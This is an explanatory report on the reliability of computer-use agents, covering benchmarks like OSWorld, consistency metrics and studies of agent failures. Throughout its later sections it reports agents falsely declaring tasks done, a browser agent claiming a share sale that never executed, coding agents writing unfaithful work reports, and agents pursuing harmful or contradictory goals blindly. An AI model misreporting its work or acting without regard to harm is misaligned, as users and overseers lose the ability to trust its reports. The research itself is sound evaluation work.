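# Reliability failures of computer-use agents: false claims of completion, shortcuts from the wrong operating system, and terminal versus graphical control

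## How computer-use agents work and how their success is measured

A computer-use agent is a language model, with its surrounding software, that carries out tasks by operating a computer's programs. A user might ask it in ordinary language to add page numbers to a document or fill in an online form, and the agent uses the word processor or browser to do so. A graphical agent sees screenshots and acts only by mouse and keyboard. A command-line agent types commands or runs scripts and reads the text output. A hybrid agent can choose between the screen and commands at each step.

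By late 2026, the best computer-use agents outscore people on the field's standard test of short desktop tasks, but they leave most long office workflows incomplete. Some of their failures follow regular patterns. They report unfinished tasks as done and press keyboard shortcuts from another operating system. The same model can also do well through a terminal and badly through the screen, or the reverse.

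### One turn of the loop

A language model takes in text and images but outputs only text, so it needs another program, called the harness, to operate the computer. OpenAI's developer guide, *Computer use*, describes how the two interact. The harness sends the model the task, and the model returns one or more actions from a short list: click, double-click, scroll, type, press a key, drag, move the pointer, wait, or take a screenshot. The model's first reply often contains only a screenshot request. The harness executes the actions in order and sends back a new screenshot, which the model uses to pick its next actions. A command-line agent follows the same loop with text instead of screenshots.

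The harness also translates the model's key names into those the machine accepts. If it shrinks the screenshot to save tokens, it must convert the model's coordinates back to the full-sized screen, or clicks will land in the wrong place. When the model returns several actions at once, it receives no new screenshot between them. If the first click opens an unexpected dialog box, the remaining actions go to that box.

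A run usually ends when the agent outputs a completion action, often called "done", which stops the run and declares success. A run can also end when the agent reports that it cannot do the task or when it uses up its step budget, the maximum number of actions allowed. OpenAI's loop has no special completion action. The run ends when a reply contains no further action, and the harness takes the remaining text as the final answer. The loop does not check that answer against what happened on the machine.

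### The formal statement

Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, write the loop as a partially observable Markov decision process, the usual mathematical model of acting on incomplete information:

$$\mathcal{M} = \langle S, O, A, T, I, R \rangle$$

Here $S$ is the set of states the computer can be in, $O$ the set of observations, such as screenshots, and $A$ the set of actions. The transition function $T: S \times A \to \Delta(S)$ assigns to each state and action a probability distribution over next states, because the same click can have different results depending on whether the page has finished loading. $I$ is the set of possible instructions. The reward function $R$ takes a full run, $(s_0, a_0, \ldots, a_{T-1}, s_T)$, and the instruction, and returns a number between 0 and 1. In the subscripts, $T$ is the number of steps. A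 task is a starting state plus an instruction.

The agent works from the instruction and its observations so far, which show only part of the computer's state. A screenshot may show thirty rows of a three-thousand-row spreadsheet, and it may not show whether the program has saved the file to disk. The agent does not see the reward either, because the scoring program computes it once, after the run ends. When the agent issues its completion action, it is therefore inferring a state it cannot fully see, and it gets no correction if it is wrong. Most failed runs end with the agent claiming success.

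### An OSWorld task from set-up to check

Most of the measurements in this field come from *OSWorld*, a benchmark that XLANG Lab at the University of Hong Kong released in April 2024. It consists of 369 tasks, each with a script that prepares the machine and another that checks the result. Testers may leave out eight tasks that depend on Google Drive, so many scores refer to 361. The tasks run on a virtual machine with Ubuntu, a version of Linux, and mostly open-source programs.

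Epoch AI, a research organisation that reviewed every task by hand, gives a typical example. A spreadsheet is open in LibreOffice Calc, and the user wants every blank cell between B1 and E30 to take the value of the cell above it. A graphical agent has to find the blanks, select them and enter the values. Each click requires grounding, which means matching the intended target to the right place on the screen. Even if the agent correctly chooses cell C7, it still has to turn "C7" into pixel coordinates, and an error of one row height puts the value in the wrong cell. Some harnesses make this easier by supplying the accessibility tree, a text description of the windows, buttons and fields on the screen that exists mainly for screen readers. The agent can then look up a button by name.

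When the agent stops, OSWorld runs its final-state check, in which a program fetches the relevant files or settings from the machine and compares them with a target. The agent's method does not affect its score. It may click through the cells of a spreadsheet or, in some OSWorld tasks, do the work mostly by script. If it leaves one cell blank, it fails, even if it declares success. A false completion is a run that ends with the agent declaring success when it did not accomplish the task. About 8% of the tasks are impossible by design, typically because the application lacks the feature the user wants, and the agent passes these only by reporting that the task can't be done.

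Final-state checks can reject sound work or accept bad work. In July 2025 the same group released a repaired version, OSWorld-Verified, after about ten people had spent two months on some 300 reported faults. XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) lists checks that had rejected sound work. One task called for double spacing in the first two paragraphs of a document, and an agent could reasonably either change or leave the empty line between them; the repaired check accepts both. Other checks had rejected spreadsheet formulas that were equivalent to the expected ones. Epoch AI also found checks that accept bad work. In one task the user wants to zoom out "a little bit" from 260%, but the check only requires a lower figure, so a useless 10% passes. Epoch AI estimates that about a tenth of the tasks have serious errors, which it considers normal for a benchmark. When a check rejects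 sound work, a count of false completions wrongly includes an agent that did the task properly and said so.

### Scores from 2024 to late 2026

When the benchmark was first released, the best model passed 12.24% of the tasks, compared with 72.36% for the people who tried them. XLANG Lab attributed the gap mainly to poor grounding and a lack of knowledge of how the programs work. In the July 2025 rerun, the best system, CoACT-1, reached 60.76%. Some models' scores varied considerably with the number of actions allowed, with OpenAI's o3 ranging from 9.1% to 23.0%.

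Agents passed the human baseline in 2026. In June, the trade magazine R&D World (2026) listed developers' own OSWorld-Verified results of 85.0% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, 83.4% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 78.7% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. As of August, the official table, as copied by the agent company Yutori (*OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard*, 2026), had a system called Intelligence-Indeed Agent in first place with 90.2%. The human baseline is weak, since the testers were college students and Epoch AI suspects that some were learning the programs as they went. And if about a tenth of the tasks are still faulty, a test on which agents score 90% can measure little further improvement.

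XLANG Lab released OSWorld 2.0 in June 2026. Its 108 workflows take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours each. Claude Opus 4.7 needed an average of 318 tool calls per task, against about 30 on the original OSWorld. According to Epoch AI, the default budget is 500 steps, and each task has about 27 weighted checkpoints, which give two scores. Full completion is the share of tasks on which every checkpoint passes, and the partial score is the average fraction of checkpoints that pass. The two scores can differ widely. An agent with a 95% chance of passing each of 27 checkpoints, independently of the others, would average 95% on the partial score but complete only about a quarter of the tasks.

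Claude Opus 4.8, which scored 83.4% on OSWorld-Verified, led the new benchmark at release with 20.6% full completion and a partial score of 54.8%. GPT-5.5 levelled off near 13% full completion. Agents lost track of constraints, missed information that arrived midway, guessed when they should have asked the user, and skipped verification. These failures were now a bigger problem than basic control of the screen. Snorkel AI, which took part in the project, reports in *Computer Use* that full completion came close to zero on the longest workflows, regardless of the step budget.

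Partial scores have risen quickly since then. OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model had a partial score of 72.6% on the tasks that work without internet access. It also scored 92.7% on ScreenSpot-Pro, which tests grounding on dense professional screens, up from 76.9% for the company's previous model. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 in November. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports a partial score of 89.3% on the offline tasks of a newer release, OSWorld 2.1, compared with 87.2% for Claude Opus 5.5, 81.5% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 79.5% for GPT-6 Astra. Astra's scores of 72.6% and 79.5% come from different releases of the benchmark, so these numbers should not be read as one series. OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra, which *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* says is better at computer use.

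Full completion is much lower. The best result listed by Steel.dev, which tracks published results, is 32.0%, for a model called Muse Spark 1.3. AnotherWrapper's *OSWorld 2.0 (Strict)* (2026) lists 41.7% for Claude Fable 5.1, but Steel.dev notes that Anthropic changed both the tasks and the grading for its Fable 5.1 run. Fable 5.2's full-completion rate is probably higher than both figures, given its partial score, but a partial score can't be converted into a full-completion rate. Any comparison of these results with the 20.6% from June needs a note on what changed.

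### Success once and success every time

A leaderboard score is an average over tasks, often from a single run. According to Yutori, for example, Claude Fable 5's 86.0% in August came from one run. Such a score doesn't measure whether the agent would pass the same tasks again. Suppose one agent always solves the same half of the tasks and fails the rest, while another solves each task half the time. Both score 50%, but a user can learn which tasks to give the first agent and can't rely on the second for any of them.

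To tell them apart, an evaluator runs the agent $n$ times on each task $x$ and counts the successes, $c_x$. Success on one attempt is the average of $c_x/n$ over all tasks. Success on at least one of $k$ attempts, written pass@$k$, and success on all $k$ attempts, written pass^$k$, are

$$\text{pass@}k = \mathbb{E}_x\left[1 - \frac{\binom{n-c_x}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\right], \qquad \text{pass\^{}}k = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{\binom{c_x}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\right].$$

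The agent that always solves the same half of the tasks has a pass@$k$ and pass^$k$ of 50% for any $k$. With ten attempts, the other agent has a pass@$k$ of about 99.9% and a pass^$k$ of about 0.1%.

Real agents fall in between. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues ran Agent S3, an agent framework, with GPT-5 ten times on each OSWorld task. It succeeded at least once on about 78% of the tasks and every time on only about 36%. For some 42% of the tasks, then, the outcome depended on the run. They went on to look for the cause with sets of three runs, and the largest effects came from what the agent knew about the task:

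| Model | One attempt | All three attempts | All three, clearer instruction | All three, retries told only "failed" | All three, retries told what was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (Agent S3) | 57.6% | 45.4% | 57.6% | 55.7% | 63.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.2% | 61.2% | 67.3% | 66.8% | 70.6% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 50.8% | 35.7% | 38.2% | 49.6% | 63.4% |

If every task were equally hard for GPT-5, a 57.6% success rate on one attempt would give only a 19% rate of success on all three attempts. The measured rate is 45.4%, so the failures are concentrated in certain tasks. GPT-5 nearly always completes some tasks, almost never completes others, and succeeds inconsistently on the rest.

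The last three columns need careful interpretation. For the clearer instructions, the researchers rewrote each task using the criteria in its checking script. For the retries, the agent got up to five more tries, and in the last column a simulated user with access to the evaluation explained what had gone wrong. An agent working in an office would not have that kind of help. Part of the gain must also come from fixing vague instructions in OSWorld itself. Still, Kimi's score rose from 35.7% to 49.6% when it was told only that it had failed, so it was already able to do some of the tasks it had missed at first.

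Randomness in the model's choice of words explains less of the variation between runs. The researchers removed it for three smaller open models by always taking the most likely next token and by making the computation independent of whatever else the server was handling. The share of tasks completed on all three attempts rose from 12.5% to 18.0% for OpenCUA and from 15.2% to 20.5% for UI-TARS-1.5, but fell from 22.2% to 16.6% for Qwen3-VL-8B. Results still varied between runs. OpenCUA passed 25.9% of single attempts but completed only 18.0% of tasks on all three. The computer environment also varies, and small differences can change a run's outcome. When two of the three runs had purely cosmetic changes to the environment, Claude Sonnet 4.6's score fell from 61.2% to 55.7%.

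The remaining possible cause was the agent's plan, which can differ from run to run even when the instruction is clear. Starting from the clearer instructions, the researchers had a model study earlier runs and write a plan based on what had worked and failed, which the agent then used in its next runs. After two rounds, the share of tasks GPT-5 completed on all three attempts rose from 57.6% to 65.1%. Claude's share fell from 67.3% to 63.2% after the first round and recovered to 66.2% after the second. The researchers guess that Claude tends to solve tasks with code, which makes changes that don't show on the screen, so the model studying its runs missed part of what had happened.

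## How often agents report success on failed tasks

When a run ends, the user often has little more than the agent's own report to go on. A benchmark also has a final-state check, so researchers can compare the report with the result. Han, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop, Recover, and Search*, did this for VLAA-GUI, an agent framework that they ran with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 361 OSWorld tasks, with up to 100 steps per task. The framework has a component that checks claims of completion, and the researchers removed it for one set of runs. In those runs the agent made 105 false claims. They accounted for 95.5% of its failed runs, and 69.6% of all its claims were correct. The other counts follow by arithmetic:

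| | Task accomplished | Task not accomplished | All runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent claimed completion | 240 | 105 | 345 |
| Agent did not claim completion | 11 | 5 | 16 |
| All runs | 251 | 110 | 361 |

In 105 cases, the agent claimed to have completed a task it had failed. In another 11, it succeeded without claiming completion. Most of these were probably impossible tasks, which the agent passes by reporting that it can't do them.

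Three different percentages can describe the same 105 runs:

- They are 95.5% of the 110 failed runs. When this agent failed, it almost always reported success.
- They are 29.1% of all 361 runs. A user who hands over a task can expect a false report about three times in ten.
- They are 30.4% of the 345 claims. A user who sees "done" faces this chance that the task isn't done.

These percentages are easy to confuse. About seven in ten of the agent's claims of completion were true, though "95.5%" might suggest that nearly all were false. The percentages for all runs and for claims are close here only because the agent claimed completion in almost every run. With the checker in place, the number of false completions fell to 91.

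### What a user learns from "done"

The agent succeeded on 69.5% of all tasks (251 of 361) and on 69.6% of the tasks it reported as "done" (240 of 345). For a user who knows this record, a "done" report should raise the estimated chance of success by only about 0.04 percentage points (calculated before rounding).

The report changes the estimate so little because the agent claimed completion after 95.6% of its successes and 95.5% of its failures. In general, let $p$ be the agent's success rate, $a$ the share of successful runs that end with a claim of completion, and $b$ the share of failed runs that do. By Bayes' rule, the share of claims that are false is

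$$P(\text{failed} \mid \text{claimed}) = \frac{(1-p)\,b}{p\,a + (1-p)\,b}.$$

If $a$ and $b$ are equal, they cancel, and the share of claims that are false is the failure rate, $1-p$. Han and colleagues describe Sonnet's completion signals as "relatively calibrated", but the agent would have been right almost as often if it had claimed completion at the end of every run.

### Harder tasks

If an agent claims completion whether or not it has succeeded, its claims become less reliable as tasks get harder. Two other studies of desktop agents fit this pattern.

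*CURA* (2026), a paper on alarms that warn of failing runs, describes an agent that failed 71 of 361 tasks. The agent claimed to have completed 64 of those 71 tasks. It ran out of steps on six, and the model provider's content filter stopped the remaining run.

Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Sequential Interaction*, found that a system called ParaGUI gave a final answer and reported success on 111 of the 125 tasks it failed. They tested it on 233 longer tasks, such as finding the cheapest offer for a phone across several shops or sorting a folder of office files by theme, and it completed 108. A planner, GPT-5.4, divides each task among up to five graphical agents, each running ByteDance's Seed-1.8 on its own desktop. The researchers reviewed the failures by hand. In the 14 where ParaGUI did not claim success, it either reported failure or reached its limit of 200 steps.

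In one false completion, a graphical agent accidentally moved some spreadsheet cells by dragging them and then recovered from the mistake. All four agents on the task reported success and the planner answered "Done", but the saved files failed the final-state check. The planner receives written summaries but no screenshots, so it had no sign that anything was wrong. More than half of the 111 false completions each began with a mistake by a single graphical agent.

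| Study | Successful runs | False completions among failed runs | Among all runs | Among claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *CURA* | 80% | 90% | 18% | about 19% |
| Han and colleagues, Sonnet 4.6 without checker | 70% | 95.5% | 29% | 30% |
| Yu and colleagues | 46% | 89% | 48% | about 51% |

For *CURA* and ParaGUI, the last column assumes that the agent claimed completion whenever it succeeded on a possible task. The models and tasks differ, so this isn't a controlled comparison. Still, the rate of reported success among failed runs hardly varies, while the share of completion claims that are false rises from about a fifth to a half. Knowing only that the agents reported success in 90% and 89% of their failures would give a user no reason to trust one more than the other.

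The ratio of false to true completion claims is higher on long office workflows. An agent that completes a fifth of its tasks but claims to have completed all of them makes four false claims for every true one.

### The step budget

Han and colleagues also ran VLAA-GUI with smaller step budgets and with a second model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash. These are the results without the checker, with the missing counts again worked out from the published percentages:

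| Model | Step budget | Failed runs | False completions | Among failed runs | Among all runs | Among claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 15 | 136 | 73 | 53.7% | 20.2% | 25.3% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 50 | 111 | 98 | 88.3% | 27.1% | 29.1% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 100 | 110 | 105 | 95.5% | 29.1% | 30.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 15 | 163 | 63 | 38.7% | 17.5% | 24.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50 | 121 | 97 | 80.2% | 26.9% | 29.4% |
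| Gemini 3 Flash | 100 | 111 | 102 | 91.9% | 28.3% | 30.2% |

When the step limit rose from 15 to 100, Sonnet's failures fell from 136 to 110, but its false completions rose from 73 to 105. At 15 steps, the harness cut off many runs before the agent had made any claim. With more steps, the agent completed some of those tasks and wrongly declared others complete.

With a larger step budget, Gemini's rate of false completion claims among failed runs rose from 38.7% to 91.9%, even though the agent succeeded more often. The share of its completion claims that were false rose by only about six points. Comparing two agents by their false completion claims among failed runs therefore means little unless they had similar budgets. An agent with a tight budget can look candid about its failures when it has only run out of steps.

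### Browser tasks with added obstacles

In *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions*, Yin, Guan and colleagues (2026) made tasks harder without changing the instructions or the success criteria. They hosted seven websites of their own, including versions of Gmail, Amazon and the brokerage Robinhood. Each agent attempted 519 tasks twice, once on the normal site and once on an altered one. An altered site might list several near-identical products, return a temporary error, or display "Saved" without saving anything. The researchers designed every alteration so that a competent user could detect and work around it.

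After each run, a program checked the site's stored data for the changes the task required. The run failed if any were missing or if the agent had changed anything it should have left alone.

Six text-based agents received each page as a text list of its elements and acted by naming the element to click or fill in. All six used the same harness, with a limit of 40 actions:

| Model | Success on normal sites | Success on altered sites | Altered runs ended by completion action | Share of those runs that failed |
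|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.1% | 44.5% | 99–100% | 54% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 63.2% | 42.6% | 99–100% | 57% |
| GPT-5.4 | 61.3% | 35.1% | 99–100% | 65% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 33.1% | 15.2% | 99–100% | 85% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 54.5% | 31.6% | about 65% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50.3% | 28.1% | about 65% | 58% |

The two Gemini and two GPT agents issued the completion action in practically every run, so a user could learn almost nothing from it about whether a run had succeeded. The action was somewhat more informative for the Claude agents. Opus 4.7 passed 31.6% of all its altered runs and 45% of those it declared finished, while Sonnet 4.6 passed 28.1% and 42%. Still, more than half of the Claude agents' completion actions came at the end of failed runs.

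Some of the Claude agents' runs without a completion action probably ended because they hit the time limit, not because the agents were cautious. Sonnet's median run took 692 seconds and Opus's took 498, compared with 61 to 189 seconds for the other four agents, and the time limits ranged from 600 to 1,200 seconds.

An agent can issue the completion action and still mention a problem in its final message, so these counts do not exactly measure false claims. Yin and colleagues searched the agents' final reasoning for words such as "saved", "confirmed" and "done". Text-based agents issued the completion action in 1,380 altered runs where a required change was missing, and their final reasoning contained such a word in 1,134 of those runs.

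One of the tasks was to return a product on the Amazon site. Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted the return, and the altered site reported success but did not record the request. The agent declared the run finished at step five without checking the order's status, which would have revealed the problem. The same model passed the task on the normal site.

In another run, Gemini 3.1 Pro had to sell all shares in the worst-performing holding and invest the proceeds in the best-performing one. The brokerage site returned errors at first, so the agent switched to a different order form. The site then showed the orders as pending and never executed them. In its final message, the agent still reported that it had sold all 92 shares and placed the order for the new ones. The run passed none of the program's eight checks.

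False success messages of this kind appeared in 504 of the 3,114 altered runs, and the agents failed 70% of those. The researchers chose obstacles that would catch an agent that doesn't check its work, so the 54–85% in the table is not an estimate for ordinary browsing. The runs on normal sites give a better idea of that rate. If the Gemini and GPT agents ended nearly all of those runs with the completion action too, between 28% and 67% of their completion claims were false.

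On a subset of 140 tasks, the obstacles also lowered people's first-attempt success rate, from 76.4% on the normal sites to 66.4% on the altered ones. The six text-based agents lost an average of 22.9 percentage points across all 519 tasks.

Three graphical agents, which saw only screenshots, ended only 38–51% of altered runs with the completion action, and 65–94% of those runs had failed. Two of the three failed mainly because they kept repeating the same action, so they often never declared the task finished.

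### Impossible tasks and the option to admit failure

An agent can avoid a false claim only if the harness gives it another way to stop, and the agents in these studies generally had one. VLAA-GUI and ParaGUI's graphical agents have an action for reporting failure. Yin and colleagues gave their agents an action for reporting that a task was impossible and told them in the prompt to verify the result before finishing.

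Impossible tasks test whether agents will report failure. *WindowsWorld* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes 12 of them among its 181 tasks on Windows machines. In one, the agent is told to download a file from a project page that doesn't exist. Others depend on missing files or on accounts the agent can't log into. The agent passes only if it reports failure within 20 steps.

Among models without an agent framework, GPT-5.2 had the best result, passing three of the 12 impossible tasks (25%) when its screenshots had numbered boxes around the clickable items. It passed none with plain screenshots and one with the accessibility tree added. The researchers tested five models with three kinds of input each, and eight of the 15 combinations passed no tasks. With only 12 tasks, a single pass changes the score by about eight percentage points, so the ranking means very little, but the generally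 low scores are harder to dismiss.

Li and colleagues attribute this to a strong tendency to hallucinate success. That is plausible, but an agent can also fail an impossible task by spending all 20 steps looking for the missing file, and they do not report how many failures were of each kind.

The UiPath agent, a commercial framework running Gemini 3 Flash, passed six of the 12 impossible tasks because it often judged tasks incomplete, but it passed under 5% of the benchmark as a whole. An agent that gave up on everything would score 100% on impossible tasks, so this score is useful only alongside the score on possible ones.

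The system in *CURA* looks for impossible tasks before the agent starts work. It correctly refused 20 of 27 impossible tasks and did not refuse any possible ones. The agent attempted the other seven and falsely reported completing all of them. Each of these attempts cost 2.8 times as much as an average task, while a refusal cost less than a cent.

The VLAA-GUI counts support the same conclusion. If its 361 tasks included the same 27 impossible ones, the agent correctly refused at most 11 of them, because only 11 of its successes came without a claim of completion. It therefore failed at least 16 of the impossible tasks. Only five of its failures came without a claim, so at least 11 of the 105 false completions were on impossible tasks.

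### Errors in the final-state check

All of these rates depend on the checks being correct. Epoch AI estimates that about a tenth of OSWorld tasks have serious errors, so the checks may have misclassified many runs. If they had wrongly rejected 20 of the 105 runs counted as Sonnet's false completions, the real number would be 85, which is 94.4% of the remaining 90 failures, 23.5% of all runs and 24.6% of completion claims. The rate among failed runs would barely change, but a user would have noticeably more reason to trust the agent. Checks that accept bad work have the opposite effect, because they count false completions as successes.

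The number of runs counted as failures also depends on how strict the check is. In the browser study, one task was to mark five unread invoice emails as read, and the run failed if the agent marked any other message as well. The researchers could classify 1,841 of the altered runs that the text-based agents failed. In 330 of these, the agent made the required changes but also made one it shouldn't have. A check for only the required changes would have counted these 330 runs as successes.

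*WindowsWorld* uses a model instead of a program as its judge. On a sample of 100 tasks, the judge agreed well with two human graders (a Cohen's kappa of 0.83 for final results, where 1 is perfect agreement), but the sample contained no impossible tasks. The judge sometimes made errors similar to the agents' own, such as accepting an action that looked successful in the run's history when another window was hiding the program's actual state.

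### Evidence from newer models

These studies used models such as Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which newer releases have since overtaken. Comparable counts do not seem to exist yet for agents that operate the screen with the latest models. The closest evidence is about coding agents. *Multi-step SWE* (2026) tests whether agents can keep building on their own code over a series of steps, using models including Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Grok 4.7. In a labelled sample of 2,157 final reports, the agents reported completion without naming a shortcoming in 52% of failed steps and 73% of successful ones.

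By the formula above, such a report should raise a user's estimate of the chance of success from 50% to about 58%. This is weak evidence, but stronger than a success report from VLAA-GUI with Sonnet 4.6. The improvement may be due to the newer models, but it may also be due to the type of work, since a coding agent can run tests and read the results.

Agents that work in text also falsely report completion. *Experience Rot* (2026) examines agents that call software tools and have outdated notes from earlier work. Even with complete documentation available, the agents reported the task as done in their final reply in 347 of 348 failed runs. The researchers counted a reply as reporting completion if it contained a term such as "created" or "updated" and no term such as "unable" or "failed".

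## Why agents stop too early and say they are done

An agent can falsely report that it has finished because of a single missed click, a faulty check, a defect in the harness, the wording of its instructions, an impossible task, or the way the developer trained the model. Several of these can affect the same run.

### A missed Save, Export or Apply

Most desktop programs keep a user's changes in memory until the user saves them. Similarly, many dialog boxes apply a new setting only when the user clicks Apply or OK. Until then, the screen shows the edited heading or the selected option, while the file or setting keeps its old value. An agent that judges by the screenshot sees the expected result and stops, but the final-state check then opens the file and finds it unchanged.

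Kodandaram, Reddy and colleagues (2026) recorded a failure of this kind in *Are We There Yet?*. For three weeks, eight blind people who rely on screen readers used a GPT-5 agent in their everyday work on Windows, giving it 1,258 commands in 12 applications. When asked to save a Word document as a PDF, the agent found the export option and selected PDF but never clicked the final Save button. A screen-reader user would have to look for the open dialog box, which a sighted user might notice at a glance.

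The agent fully completed 52.5% of the commands. It partly completed another 431, carrying out an average of 68.3% of the necessary steps before going wrong. Human annotators found a termination failure in 76 of these partly completed attempts (17.6%). The researchers later ran the same commands with four other models, and the combined share for all five was 19.1% (410 of 2,148).

A termination failure can also mean stopping too late, so these percentages are not rates of false completion. In one run the agent created a new Excel sheet as requested but failed to output "done" and kept adding sheets. The researchers describe missed final clicks, like the one in the PDF case, as a separate problem. A save can also fail because the agent presses a shortcut that does nothing on that operating system.

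### Checking the plan instead of the request

An agent usually turns a request into a series of steps. If it drops a requirement, it can finish every step and still fail. Kodandaram and colleagues found that GPT-5 had dropped at least one of the user's requirements in 20.6% of its partly completed attempts. When a user asked for Arial at size 14, for example, agents sometimes changed the font but not the size.

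Long tasks have more requirements for an agent to lose track of. *StructAgent* (2026) describes a spreadsheet task in which the agent had to enter the host city of three machine-learning conferences for every year from 2013 to 2019, 21 cells in all. The agent claimed completion after filling eight. Each step in such a task can look reasonable, and the missing entries show only when something checks the whole table. The framework ran that check, rejected the claim, and kept the task open until all 21 cities were entered.

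Requirements can also change during a run. In a purchase-order task in *OSWORLD 2.0* (2026), a new chat message replaces one of the rules while the agent is busy with a different request. Another message later corrects the spending limit and the rules on vendors. Agents often failed to repair decisions they had made under the old rules. Verification was the main activity in only 9.8% of the five-step stretches the researchers classified, and recovery and repair together took up less than 7% of the budget for every model.

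Coding agents make the same mistake, and their written reports show what they checked. In one case from *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026), the task called for a dropdown menu of domains on a web page. The agent updated one form and the server code, the program built without errors, and the agent reported that all changes were in place. But the page had separate controls for adding and editing entries, and these still used text boxes. The successful build showed only that the code compiled. In that study, 235 of the unfaithful claims (69.3%) overstated success, and 110 of those overstated how complete the work was.

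Explicitly asking an agent to verify its work does not always prevent a false claim of completion. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) reproduces a conversation in which a developer asked an agent to re-check a feature item by item and confirm that it worked. The agent went through its documentation checklist and the relevant code, and reported that 10 of 10 tasks were complete. The developer then tried to add an extra IP address and got an error, because the database lacked the necessary column.

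Forgetting the requirements probably explains some premature claims of completion on very long tasks, but it doesn't fit the results in *Finding the Right Fit* (2026). The paper examined 45 command-line tasks that an agent running the model Kimi K3 had failed. The agent wrote a final report in 35 of them, and all 35 reports stated that it had verified every requirement. The framework had condensed the agent's history in only one of the benchmark's 63 tasks, so the requirements were nearly always still available to it. In three cases, the agent noticed a problem and dismissed it, and the benchmark's test then failed on that item.

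### Software that reports or accepts success without evidence

Some harnesses end the run as soon as the model outputs "done", regardless of the state of the machine. Others also return a success message for an action that had no effect.

In *Understanding Tool-Mediated Interaction Failures in Agentic GUI Software* (2026), Shao, Liu and colleagues looked for such defects in 40 open-source applications that let a model operate a browser, desktop or phone, using the versions current on 1 January 2026. They picked 208 candidates from about 2,000 bug reports and confirmed 99 of them from developers' fixes or by reproducing the failure. They then searched the other applications for the same mistakes and reproduced each match, which brought the total to 335 failures.

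In one failure, a user asked the agent in the UI-TARS-desktop application to send a greeting on WhatsApp. UI-TARS-desktop had shrunk its own window to a small transparent status panel that stayed on top of the desktop. The agent typed the greeting and clicked where it saw the Send button. But the panel covered that spot, so the operating system delivered the click to the panel and the message never went out.

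In another application, gemini-browser, the agent said a file was saved when nothing had written it. The researchers found defects of this type in 13 of the 40 applications. Besides false claims of success, that count also includes cases in which an agent tried to act on something that didn't exist, such as item 70 on a screen with 66 items.

Timing can also produce false feedback. The application cua returned success for a key press before the operating system had redrawn the screen, so the next screenshot still showed the old state. Skyvern, a browser agent the researchers examined separately, had a function that acted on a page and immediately returned "completed" without checking the page again.

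In 119 of the 335 failures, the software behaved wrongly without crashing or stopping with an error. The same missing checks recur across many projects. The counts don't measure how often software fails in ordinary use, because the researchers went looking for defects and counted each application in which they reproduced one. Shao and colleagues also wrote a program that searches source code for these missing checks. In 20 other applications, it found 86 of 112 known defects and raised 64 false alarms.

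A more capable model can't fully make up for a harness that returns false information. The model may notice the contradiction if the next screenshot shows it, but a screenshot taken too early won't show it.

### Instructions that discourage admitting failure

The system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every task, specifies how the agent may stop. *MacAgentBench* (Fu, Fu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of tasks on Apple computers, reprints the prompts used for different models. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro received one in the style of OSWorld. It lets the model output DONE or FAIL, but contains the instructions "don't easily say" FAIL and "try your best to do the task". It has no similar warning about DONE.

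The other prompts differ considerably:

| Prompt for | How the agent reports success | How the agent reports failure |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro | DONE, when it thinks the task is done | FAIL, but not "easily" |
| UI-TARS | An action called "finished" | No action available |
| InternVL3.5, ScaleCUA | An action called "terminate", with "success" as the default status | The same action, with the status changed to "failure" |
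| OpenCUA | A "terminate" action | The same action, which the prompt tells it to use if the task isn't possible |
| Agent S3 framework | "Done", with a warning not to judge by appearances | "Fail", when it is thoroughly stuck |

With the UI-TARS prompt, an agent that recognises an impossible task can only call it finished or carry on until it runs out of steps. With the InternVL3.5 and ScaleCUA prompt, an agent that leaves out the status reports success by default.

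Discouraging agents from giving up early makes sense because they can miss features that exist. In the blind-user study, an agent failed to find Word's custom margin settings and wrongly reported that no such option existed. A prompt that made it easier to report failure might cause more of these errors.

Fu and colleagues did not test how the wording of their prompts affects false completions, so the wording is a plausible cause, but the size of its effect is unknown. It is not the whole explanation, since the agents in Yin and colleagues' browser study made many false claims despite an instruction to verify their work.

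### Impossible and contradictory tasks

An agent can also go wrong by starting a task that it should have questioned. Shayegani, Hines and colleagues (2025), in *Just Do It!?*, call this tendency blind goal-directedness, which means pursuing a goal regardless of whether it is feasible, safe or sensible in context. They wrote 90 tasks for OSWorld's Ubuntu machines, 30 for each of three situations:

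- The request looks harmless, but something the agent finds along the way makes it harmful, such as a threat in a text file that the user wants posted as a comment.
- The request is ambiguous, and a guess can do damage. In one task the user wants to run a script that tidies a folder, but the folder holds two scripts and one deletes everything.
- The request contradicts itself or can't be carried out. One user wants to protect confidential files by giving everyone full access to them.

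The researchers tested nine models, all from 2025 or earlier, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek-R1. Each agent could take up to 15 steps. The model o4-mini judged whether the agent had shown an intention to pursue the goal blindly and whether it had carried out that intention. On 48 runs that people also labelled, the judge agreed with them 93.75% of the time.

On average, the agents showed blind intentions in 80.8% of the tasks and carried them out in 41.3%. Claude Opus 4 had the lowest rate of blind intentions, at 63.3%, and DeepSeek-R1 the highest, at 95.5%. When requests were contradictory or impossible, the agents showed blind intentions in 87.4% of the tasks on average but carried them out in only 28.9%, partly because nearly half of these tasks can't be done at all.

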